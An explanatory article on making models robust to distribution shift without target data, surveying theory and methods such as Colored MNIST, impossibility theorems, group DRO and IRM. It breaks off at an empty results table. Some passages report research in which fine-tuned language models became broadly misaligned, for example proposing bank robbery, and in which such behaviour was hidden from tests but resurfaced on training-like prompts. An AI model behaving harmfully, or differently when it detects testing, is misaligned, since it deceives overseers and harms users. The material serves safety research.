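# Making models robust to distribution shift without data from the target distribution

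## What it means to have no data from the target distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason that models with good test scores perform poorly in practice. For example, a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals may be used at another, or an assistant tested on short questions may be given long tasks. The usual remedy is to collect examples from the new setting and train on those too. Sometimes the developer has no such examples and must prepare the model, or a safety measure for it, without them.

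The training distribution is the population of inputs and labels from which the training examples come. A label is the right answer for an input, such as "tumour" for a slide. The target distribution is the population of inputs that the model will receive in use. Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a population that differs from the training distribution. When there is no shift, the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), is the same in training and in use (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*). Plain training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error on the pooled training data. It is well founded when there is no shift because, given enough examples, the error on the training set comes close to the error in use, so a model that minimises one nearly minimises the other.

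### How the target can differ

In the simplest case, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which shifts arise naturally. One contains tissue slides, with training slides from some hospitals and test slides from a different one. The slides look different from hospital to hospital, but what counts as a tumour does not change. Another contains wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, and the test photographs come from cameras that were not used for training.

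Group proportions can also change when every group is already familiar. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a weighted mixture of groups whose weights can differ between training and use. On their satellite images, a model that classifies land use was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If 80% of the images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, its accuracy would be about 51%. Reversing those proportions would lower it to about 37% without introducing any new kinds of images.

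The third change, in the relation between a cue and the label, causes the most trouble in what follows. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cow pictures show green pastures and most camel pictures show deserts, so the network learns to classify the landscape and misclassifies a cow on a beach. The pasture is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target distribution.

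A cue is "spurious" here if its relation to the label changes across domains, though people often use the word to mean "not a cause". *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a small example with three classifiers. The first relied on direct causes of the label and had a 20% error rate in every domain. The second relied only on an effect of the label, and its error was 3% and 5% in two training domains and 4% in the target. The third used the causes plus an unstable feature, and its error was 1% and 4% in training but 49% in the target. A developer without target data has not seen how such a feature's relation to the label changes there.

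### Colored MNIST

The standard example is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label at a chosen rate. An environment is a subset of the training data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. Colored MNIST has two training environments, where colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of cases, while in the target it agrees in 10%.

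A model might learn a rule that uses only the colour, which scores 85% on the pooled training data and 10% in the target, or one that uses only the shape of the digit, which scores 75% in both because a quarter of the labels are wrong in both. The example needs this label noise, because without it the shape rule would be perfect and nothing would make plain training favour colour.

Actual networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. Plain training produced a network with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the target. No rule based on colour and shape can beat 85% on average in training, because colour is the better bet where the two disagree, so the network had presumably memorised some of the noisy examples. When the researchers removed the colour before training, the same procedure gave 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the target. The network could therefore learn the shapes, but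 colour was the better cue by the only measure that training used.

That measure was reasonable. If colour agrees with the label at some rate *q* in the target, the colour rule scores *q* there and the shape rule scores 75%, so colour is the better choice whenever *q* is above 75%. Colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time in both training environments, so a test on held-out training images would also favour colour. The developer needs to know *q*, and Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that this sort of uncertainty does not shrink as the training sample grows.

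### What the developer may use

Researchers classify settings by how much of the target distribution the developer sees. Names vary between papers, but *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the same main distinctions as Tamang and colleagues. Test-time adaptation falls between their categories.

| Setting | Target data the developer may use | What they would reveal in Colored MNIST |
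|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Labelled examples, before release | Colour, read in reverse, is right 90% of the time |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs without labels, before release | Colour and shape agree in 30% of images, against 67.5% in training |
| Test-time adaptation | Inputs without labels, as they arrive in use | The same, but only once the model is already answering |
| Domain generalisation | None | Nothing beyond the training data, where colour's reliability varied between 80% and 90% |

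Colour and shape agree when both match the final label or both differ from it. The probability of agreement is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675 in the pooled training data and 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30 in the target. Unlabelled target images are therefore enough to detect the shift but not to correct for it, since agreement could also fall to 30% if colour had stayed reliable and shape had become misleading.

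Test-time adaptation changes all or part of the model while it is in use. One of the earliest methods, according to *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), used the incoming data to update the statistics with which a network rescales its internal signals. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) distinguishes this from source-free adaptation, in which the developer has the whole target set at once rather than a stream. The boundary between test-time adaptation and domain generalisation is less clear. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a method for outlining structures in medical scans. Before each prediction, the method matches the incoming image's brightness histogram to the training images. The paper classes this as domain generalisation because the model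 stays fixed and no target image enters training, although each prediction uses the incoming image's histogram, which was unknown at release.

Domain generalisation, in the strict sense, means learning from one or more training environments for use in an unseen one, with no target data at all. Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization*, aim to generalise to a new domain without labelled or unlabelled examples from it. Berezovskiy and Morozov (2023), in *Weight Averaging Improves Knowledge Distillation under Domain Shift*, exclude target data from model selection as well as training. Model selection is the choice among methods, settings or saved versions of a model, and it is easy to use target data by accident at this stage. For example, a researcher who trains a colour network and a shape network, then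 keeps whichever does better on the target images, has used target data even though neither network trained on it.

A developer with no target data can still have a great deal of other data. Generic inputs are ordinary text or chat prompts collected without regard to the target, such as the documents used for pretraining (the first, very broad stage of a language model's training) or public collections of instructions and replies. They do not count as target data because the developer would have assembled the same collection whatever the target turned out to be. A large enough collection will contain some text that happens to resemble the target, but the developer cannot tell which text that is. But if someone filters the collection with a particular deployment in mind, the filter carries information about the target, even if every document in the collection is public.

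### The same problem in language models

Developers commonly adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. To save memory, they often train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter (usually a type called LoRA), and leave the rest of the model fixed. The smaller dataset usually covers one kind of task, but people then use the resulting model for other tasks too.

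*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. One of their models, trained on bad advice about cars, proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

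*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fine-tuned with adapters. Each version of the model answered 24 open-ended questions, and another model graded the answers for alignment and coherence. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the answers were misaligned. This rose to 4.01% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 19.75% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. These results come from single runs, and the size of the effect depends on the dataset. The effect was much larger inside the training domain, where about half of the answers were misaligned for both datasets.

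The content of the examples matters as well as their subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original experiments found no such change after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. But in the small model of Kaczér and colleagues, secure code raised misaligned answers to 1.34%, while good medical advice left them at zero.

The training distribution here is a set of coding requests answered with insecure code, and the target distribution is whatever users ask next. The rules "write insecure code" and "be harmful" fit the training examples equally well, much as colour and shape both fit the digits in Colored MNIST. Unlike in Colored MNIST, where a skill the developer wanted failed to carry over, here a trait carried over much further than the examples gave anyone reason to expect.

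How far emergent misalignment spreads is partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 822 chat prompts with the fine-tuning data, using the internal activations that each produced in the original model. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the centre of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the same content, from advice to code or from code to advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. These results suggest that emergent misalignment is more like ordinary generalisation than a sudden change of character. But predicting harm this way requires the prompts, which a developer without target data does not have.

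### Why the data may be missing

Developers often have no examples of the use a safety measure is meant for, because that use does not exist yet. A hospital that will buy a diagnostic system next year has contributed no data to it this year, and Koh and colleagues observe that collecting a training set that spans every domain of interest is often infeasible. The problem is greater for general-purpose language models because, as Wang and colleagues note, part of their appeal is that they solve problems their creators did not anticipate. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model likewise has to choose its defences before the customers upload anything. Kaczér and colleagues imitated this situation by selecting protective training examples with misaligned models that had not trained on the dataset being defended against.

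Data from the target distribution can also be missing because nobody has imagined the failure. According to Li and colleagues, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Before that, a team that fine-tuned a model on code would have had little reason to ask it for lifestyle advice, even though inputs of that kind were easy to obtain.

Privacy can also leave a developer without data from the target distribution. Many relevant records may exist, such as patients' scans or conversations that a company has promised its clients not to read, but the developer has no right to them.

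The last reason is the most awkward, because the developer may believe they already have the data. If a model behaves differently when tested, the test prompts are not a sample of the target distribution, however many there are. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which several common remedies, including further fine-tuning on harmless data, hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the behaviour still appeared on prompts that resembled the training context. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if the tests lack some feature that the behaviour depends on.

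Training on as many kinds of data as possible, in the hope of including the target, does not always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this approach with guard models, classifiers that read a conversation and score it as safe or unsafe. More varied training data reliably improved the detection of scheming, but for other failures it improved detection little or made it worse.

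*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in images, concludes that without target data the only option is to train a model that generalises to unseen domains. For safety measures the choice is somewhat wider, and researchers have proposed five ways to make up for the missing data. If the training data come from several environments, a developer can look for relations that hold in all of them and train the model to rely on those. If the model already behaves well, the developer can limit how far fine-tuning changes it, for instance by holding its answers to generic inputs steady. A developer can also induce the unwanted trait during training, for example by asking for it in the prompt, so that fine-tuning is less likely to make the trait part of the model's ordinary behaviour. A fourth approach is to teach the model the intended behaviour and the reasons for it,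 in the hope that it will apply those reasons in cases that no example covered. Finally, a developer who doubts that any of this will generalise can build a detector for unfamiliar inputs and send those to a person or a more cautious system.

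## Why training data alone cannot decide how a model generalises

All five approaches face the same objection. Many different rules fit the same training data, and those rules can make different predictions on any input outside it. So nobody can make general guarantees about a model's behaviour on the target distribution without data from it, or at least an explicit assumption about how it relates to the training distribution.

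### Rules that agree on the training data

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner sees that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Two functions that fit these values are f₁(x) = x, which most people would guess, and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where the answer is the remainder after division by 19. The second fits because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. The two functions disagree at all 16 other inputs. For an input of 0, for example, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9.

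The general result, one of several known as no-free-lunch theorems, can be proved by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for *m* inputs. Then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit those outputs. At any unseen input, each possible output is correct for exactly one in *k* of these functions. In the example, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three values, and whatever the learner predicts for 0 is right for one in 19 of them. A cleverer algorithm would do no better averaged over all these functions, because they all produce the same training data and the algorithm has no other information.

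Restricting the candidate rules to a small family does not decide between f₁ and f₂. Learning theory shows that a rule from a small family usually does about as well on new examples from the same population as on its training examples. But both functions belong to families with 361 members here, f₁ to the straight lines and f₂ to the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one family to the other.

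Experience with earlier problems does not determine how a model generalises either, because learning which rules tend to work is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes one fixed function and survives each day only if it gives the right answer for that day's input. If the first generation contains every function equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

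The same counting applies to all machine learning, yet machine learning works. This is partly because, without distribution shift, a developer can check the result. A random sample of held-out examples gives a fair estimate of a rule's error in use, however the developer chose the rule. If f₁ were correct, a few such examples would show that f₂ is wrong. With distribution shift, as in Colored MNIST, the held-out examples come from a different population than the one the rule will be used on, so they no longer give a fair estimate.

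### "Grue" and "saferous"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the 1950s with the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

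Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial because we define it in terms of "green" and "blue", which requires mentioning a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and no longer holds in deployment, which might be that it is before a certain date, that requests are short, or that the user writes in English. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trains a model only on safe responses has also trained it only on saferous ones, so the data fit both descriptions equally well. On this view, most jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) work by making a condition like this false.

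More testing under the same conditions cannot distinguish the two, because E also holds during the tests. The hidden emergent misalignment described earlier returns on prompts that resemble the training context, which suggests that real models' behaviour can depend on conditions of this kind. However, the argument shows only that a saferous model is compatible with the training data, not that ordinary training would produce one.

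### An impossibility theorem

No-free-lunch theorems allow the unseen part of the world to be anything at all, and a developer would normally assume more than that. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which common assumptions are enough. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the target, so it has more to work with than a developer who has no target data. They considered three assumptions about a family of candidate rules H:

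- Covariate shift: each input has the same label probabilities in training and in the target.
- Small discrepancy: for any two rules in H, the inputs on which they disagree are about equally common in training and in the target.
- Low joint error: some rule in H has a low error on both distributions.

One of their theorems shows that covariate shift and small discrepancy together do not guarantee that a learner will succeed on the target distribution. The theorem applies when the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. There are then training and target distributions of inputs, with as small a discrepancy as one likes, on which every learner can fail. For any learner, however large its samples, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and gives the learner an error of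 at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.

The proof uses two targets that the learner cannot tell apart. For example, the inputs could be points on a line, with each rule in H splitting the line at some threshold. The training inputs lie at the odd hundredths (0.01, 0.03 and so on) and all have the label 0. The target inputs lie at the even hundredths. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of both sets, so the discrepancy is small, and closer spacing makes it smaller. The target labels could be either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no input occurs in both the training and target distributions. The learner also receives the same data in both cases, so its error rates on the two possible targets add up to 100%. It is therefore wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

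The target inputs in this construction never occur in training, which is also likely in realistic problems. Ben-David and colleagues point out that these problems have far more possible inputs than examples, so the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. For example, two photographs from different cameras are never identical. Without shared inputs, the covariate shift assumption places almost no restriction on the target labels.

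They also show that using unlabelled target inputs can make a model worse. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and are labelled 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. Among rules that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, the one that best fits the training data has its threshold at 0.7. If all the target inputs lie above 0.9 and keep the label 1, this rule is wrong on every one of them, and reweighting the training examples to match the target inputs removes the error. But the learner would see the same data if the target labels were 0, and then plain training would be right every time and reweighting would always be wrong.

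Small discrepancy and low joint error are sufficient together, because the gap between a rule's training error and its target error is at most their sum. But checking the discrepancy requires target inputs, and checking the joint error requires target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the situation can be drastically different when some target labels are available. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without them, making the training and target inputs look alike cannot create labels for regions where the training data have none.

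*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for learners with no target data. Its main example is a learner that sees short inputs and must then handle longer ones. Neither tolerating some error nor drawing the training and test sets at random removes the difficulty. A guarantee still requires an assumption about how the region the learner has seen relates to the region where it will be tested.

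### What a causal diagram buys

Guarantees are still possible if they rest on a stated assumption. Jalaldoust and colleagues developed a method called partial transportability for working out what such an assumption can guarantee. The developer draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The process that sets a variable's value from its causes is called a mechanism. The developer marks every mechanism that may differ between training and target, and assumes that the others stay the same.

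The method then searches every possible world consistent with the diagram and the training data for the one in which a given classifier has the highest target error. This gives a tight upper bound on the error, meaning that the bound could not be lower without a further assumption.

When the variables take only a few values, the search can be exact. If the label and its one cause are both binary, the label can depend on the cause in four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to the cause or the opposite of the cause. Each of these can occur with either value of the cause, which gives eight possibilities, and a world assigns a probability to each. Finding the highest error is then a linear optimisation problem. For images, a neural network represents each mechanism. Networks for a mechanism that must not change share their weights across domains, and training adjusts all the networks to fit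 the training data while making the classifier's target error as high as possible. With this method, the bound is exact only in the limit of large samples.

A test on a single target can greatly understate a classifier's worst-case error. The classifier from the previous section that used direct causes and an unstable feature had an error of 49% in one target, but its error is about 90% in the worst target that the diagram allows. The error of the classifier that used only an effect of the label stays at about 5%, because the mechanism behind that effect is the same in every target the diagram allows.

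In their Colored MNIST experiment, Jalaldoust and colleagues allowed only the mechanism that sets colour to change. Plain training gave a worst-case error of about 0.95. Group-robust training, which minimises the error in the worst training environment, gave 0.90, and invariant training, which looks for features with a constant relation to the label, gave 0.65. All three did worse than random guessing, which has an error of 0.50. A classifier trained on greyscale images had an error of 0.25, the lowest possible when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

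The same search can also produce a better classifier. The procedure, called Causal Robust Optimization, alternates between two steps:

1. Find the worst world for the current classifier and generate data from it.
2. Add these data to those from earlier rounds, and retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error on any of the generated datasets.

The procedure stops when a new worst world is hardly worse than those already in the collection. On Colored MNIST, it began with a random classifier. The first world it found happened to link green almost perfectly with the label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next worst world reversed the link, which drove the error close to 1. In the combined data from both worlds, colour no longer predicted the label, so the classifier learned the shapes of the digits instead. Its worst-case error was about 0.25, even though the images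 kept their colour.

Jalaldoust and colleagues say that comparing this result directly with the other training methods would be unfair, because only their procedure had the diagram. The diagram specified that colour might change and that the link between digit and label would not, which the training data could not reveal. If the diagram had allowed both to change, no classifier could have guaranteed better results than guessing. It is also unclear what the equivalent diagram would be for a chat assistant, whose inputs do not come divided into variables like digit and colour.

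### When removing a spurious cue costs too much

Even with enough data and a correct assumption, finding the stable features may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several environments in which the label always depends on the same hidden combination of features, while a spurious feature follows the label more closely in some environments than in others. The researchers constructed cases in which a moderate number of examples is enough to identify the stable combination. An exhaustive search would find it, but the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Any fast algorithm that found it from the same amount of data would also solve the problem of picking out the few relevant features among many, which they assume to be computationally hard.

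How much this matters depends on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers widely believe this problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from it. The result also concerns the worst case. In their construction, the spurious feature is easy to spot because its correlation with the label varies between environments, but finding what should replace it is computationally hard.

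A more basic obstacle is a lack of variety in the training environments. In the linear version of the problem, if the spurious features are related to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data from those environments can identify the stable combination of features. Zhou and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for exposing every spurious direction, which requires at least one more environment than there are spurious directions. If each environment is a hospital, that would mean collecting data from many hospitals. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

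Their experiments show a milder version of the computational gap. On small synthetic problems, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. They also trained classifiers on Colored MNIST and measured accuracy on images with a different relation between colour and label:

| Training | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 82.0% | 93.0% |
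| Colour images, with colour information suppressed | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Invariant training | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Plain training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

These figures must come from a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise than the original, where a classifier trained on greyscale images cannot exceed about 75% accuracy. Training on greyscale images, which builds in the knowledge that colour is irrelevant, beat plain training by 13 percentage points with 500 examples and by three with 2,000. Zhou and colleagues warn that the gap does not prove the problem is computationally hard for deep networks, partly because the greyscale classifier receives different inputs. They also count Colored MNIST among the easier cases, where the spurious cue is simple and its correlation with the label varies strongly. A shortage of data probably explains the gap better than computational hardness does.

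### Why real shifts may be easier

The usual reply is that real shifts are not arbitrary, as with the tumour slides, where only the appearance changes between hospitals. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) shows how such shared structure can restore a guarantee that good performance in the training environments carries over to new ones. There is no such guarantee if environments can differ in any way, but there is one for a linear rule if the inputs with a given label follow a normal distribution in every environment and there are enough training environments. The number required grows with the number of input features and with the inverse square of the tolerated error. The developer still has to assume that the new environment comes from the same population as the training environments.

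The no-free-lunch argument also counts every function equally, which no real learner does. Ebtekar and colleagues build their account on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Program length depends on the programming language, so they let programs use all the information already available, including software libraries and the weights of pretrained models. A rule is then "accessible" if a short program can specify it using this information. In the earlier example, a learner could settle on f₁ after seeing only that 4 gives 4, but nobody has a short way to single out f₂ until all three values are known.

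They prove that this idealised learner can do much worse than another predictor only if the other predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. Nobody can run the idealised learner, because its predictions are not computable, but neural networks seem to share some of its preference for simple rules. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. It is still unknown whether this extends to short programs in general and to the training methods people use in practice.

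This reply does answer the most extreme form of the objection. Behaving safely until some arbitrary date is one of countless rules that fit the training data, but a learner that favours accessible rules is unlikely to learn it. The reply also explains how a pretrained model can generalise well from a few examples that would, on their own, leave its behaviour on new inputs almost entirely undetermined. Its weights already contain a lot of information about which distinctions people care about.

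The theorem only compares the idealised learner with other predictors, and all of them may do badly, so it does not establish that the model will be right in the target distribution. It also assumes that the learner is shown each answer before making the next prediction, and a model that stays fixed after release gets no such correction. Finally, the bound applies to a loss that rewards well-hedged probabilities, and it fails for some specially constructed sequences if one counts mistakes instead.

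The more accessible rule is also not always the intended one. In Colored MNIST, classifying by colour is much simpler than recognising ten handwritten digits, and it fits the training labels better. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which image classifiers recognise water birds by the water behind them. They suggest asking whether the idealised learner would make the same mistake from the same information. If it would, a better algorithm will not help, and the developer has to supply whatever lets people see the mistake.

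Pretraining may supply the information that the training data lacks, since a model that has read about birds has some idea that a bird's species doesn't change when it is on dry land. But pretraining can also make an unwanted rule easier to learn. Emergent misalignment may be an example, since "be harmful" is probably an easier rule to learn for a model that already knows what harmful behaviour looks like.

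We cannot tell from past success which of these will happen. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets and neural networks share a bias towards low complexity, which would explain why one kind of model works in so many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this, but they point out that anyone who argues from past success assumes that the next problem will resemble earlier ones. The developer of a safety measure assumes this too, and also assumes that "safe" is an easier rule for the model to learn than "safe while E holds". The second assumption seems reasonable when E is an arbitrary condition such as a date, but it is much less reasonable when E is something the model can readily recognise, such as whether a conversation looks like a test.

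## Learning what stays constant across several training environments

A developer without target data may still have training data from several sources, and the differences between those sources are useful. If a cue predicts the label well in one hospital's slides and less well in another's, it may fail completely in a third. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually destroy this information by shuffling all the examples together before training. The makers of MNIST, for example, mixed digits collected from different writers under different conditions so that the training and test sets would look alike. Methods based on this observation keep the sources separate, or try to reconstruct them, and look for rules that work in all of them.

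### When a low average hides a bad environment

A model can have a low average error and still do badly in many environments. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give an example with two rules for predicting a binary label. The first rule is wrong 30% of the time in every environment. The second is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, in the rest. Plain training chooses the second rule because its average error is 25%. A developer who minimises the highest error in any environment would choose the first.

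Dwork and colleagues then ask how many environments this worst-case procedure needs. They assume that the training environments and any future ones are random draws from the same population, and that some rule in the family has acceptable error in all of them. They assume nothing else about how the environments are related.

The answer depends on a quantity *d* called the domain shattering dimension. For an error threshold τ and a margin α, *d* is the size of the largest set of environments such that, however one divides the set in two, some rule in the family has an error below τ − α in every environment in one part and above τ in every environment in the other. If *d* is large, a rule's success in the environments seen so far is weak evidence of how it will do in others.

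After training on *n* environments, the rule with the lowest worst-case error exceeds the threshold τ in only a small fraction of new environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, this fraction is at most of the order of

(*d* log² *n* + log(1/δ)) / *n*.

Ignoring the logarithms, halving the share of bad environments therefore takes twice as many training environments. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general, if the family of environments can be made slightly larger. They show that *d* is at most about the VC dimension times log(1/α). Any family of rules that can be learned from enough examples in one environment can therefore generalise to new environments, given enough training environments.

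The number *n* counts environments, not examples, so a million slides from three hospitals still give *n* = 3. The guarantee also covers only environments from the same population as the training environments. That restriction may be reasonable for hospitals in one country, but it is much less reasonable for a chat assistant, because people will use it in ways that don't resemble any training source.

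### Training for the worst group

The standard method for minimising the highest error is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large neural networks. If θ stands for the model's weights and Lᵢ(θ) for its average loss on group *i* (the loss is a number that measures how wrong the answers are), the objective is:

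minimise over θ: the maximum over groups *i* of Lᵢ(θ)

The idea is to always train on the group the model currently handles worst. This protects against any change in the groups' proportions, because the average loss on a mixture of groups cannot be higher than the loss on the worst of them.

In these experiments, a group is a combination of a label and a suspected spurious cue, though a group can also be an environment. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the background to the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Plain training reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but only 60.0% on the worst group.

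Group DRO can fail to fix this when a network is large enough to fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is almost nothing left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender, plain training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO did much better when the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large weights. With early stopping, its worst-group accuracy was 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

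Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. These labels are expensive, and someone must already suspect that a feature such as the background or the person's gender is a spurious cue.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that worst-case training can still favour a spurious cue. Under mild conditions, its solution is also a solution for some weighted average of the environments' errors. A spurious cue that is useful in every training environment is useful for any such average. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour rule has an error of 20% in its worse training environment and the shape rule has an error of 25% in both, so minimising the worst error still favours colour.

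"Invariant Risk Minimization" illustrates its method with an example in which the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. In an environment where σ² is 10, the best linear prediction from both inputs is about 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂. Where σ² is 20, it is about 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂. But the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments. If X₂ were stuck at a million in a new environment, both formulas that use X₂ would be very wrong, while the prediction from X₁ alone would be unaffected. The change in the coefficients between the training environments is a sign that X₂ is not a stable basis for prediction.

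Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this sign during training. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is:

minimise over Φ and *w*: Σₑ Rₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every training environment

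The intuition is to keep only those features whose best use is the same everywhere. Checking the condition exactly would require a separate optimisation for each environment at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty in practice:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rₑ(*w*Φ) with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)²]

Here *w* is a number that multiplies the model's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment. A model that classifies the Colored MNIST digits by colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and overconfident in the one where colour is right 80% of the time, so it incurs a penalty in both. A model that uses shape with 75% confidence incurs no penalty in either.

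IRM requires each training example to be labeled with its environment, and the environments must have different distributions. Two random halves of a dataset won't work because they have the same distribution. Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an invariance found in training holds in all environments, provided there are enough training environments. The theorem requires about *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* of them, where *d* is the number of input features and *r* is the rank of the representation (roughly, how many independent features it keeps). With 100 features and a rank of 10, that is about 100 environments. The paper calls this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models. In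 the worst-case analysis by Jalaldoust and colleagues, invariant training did worse than guessing on Colored MNIST.

### Retraining on a first model's mistakes

The labels that these methods need are often unavailable. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to find the neglected groups automatically. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited time, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set *E*.
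2. Train a second model on all the data, with the examples in *E* counted λ times.

The second model's objective is:

minimise over θ: λ · (total loss on *E*) + (total loss on all other examples)

The idea is that a briefly trained model learns the easy spurious cue first, so its mistakes are mostly examples where the cue misleads. This is roughly what happened on the Waterbirds dataset, where images of waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the model's errors. The model misclassified 87.5% of these images.

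The table shows accuracy on the worst group. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words like "never" correlate with contradiction.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
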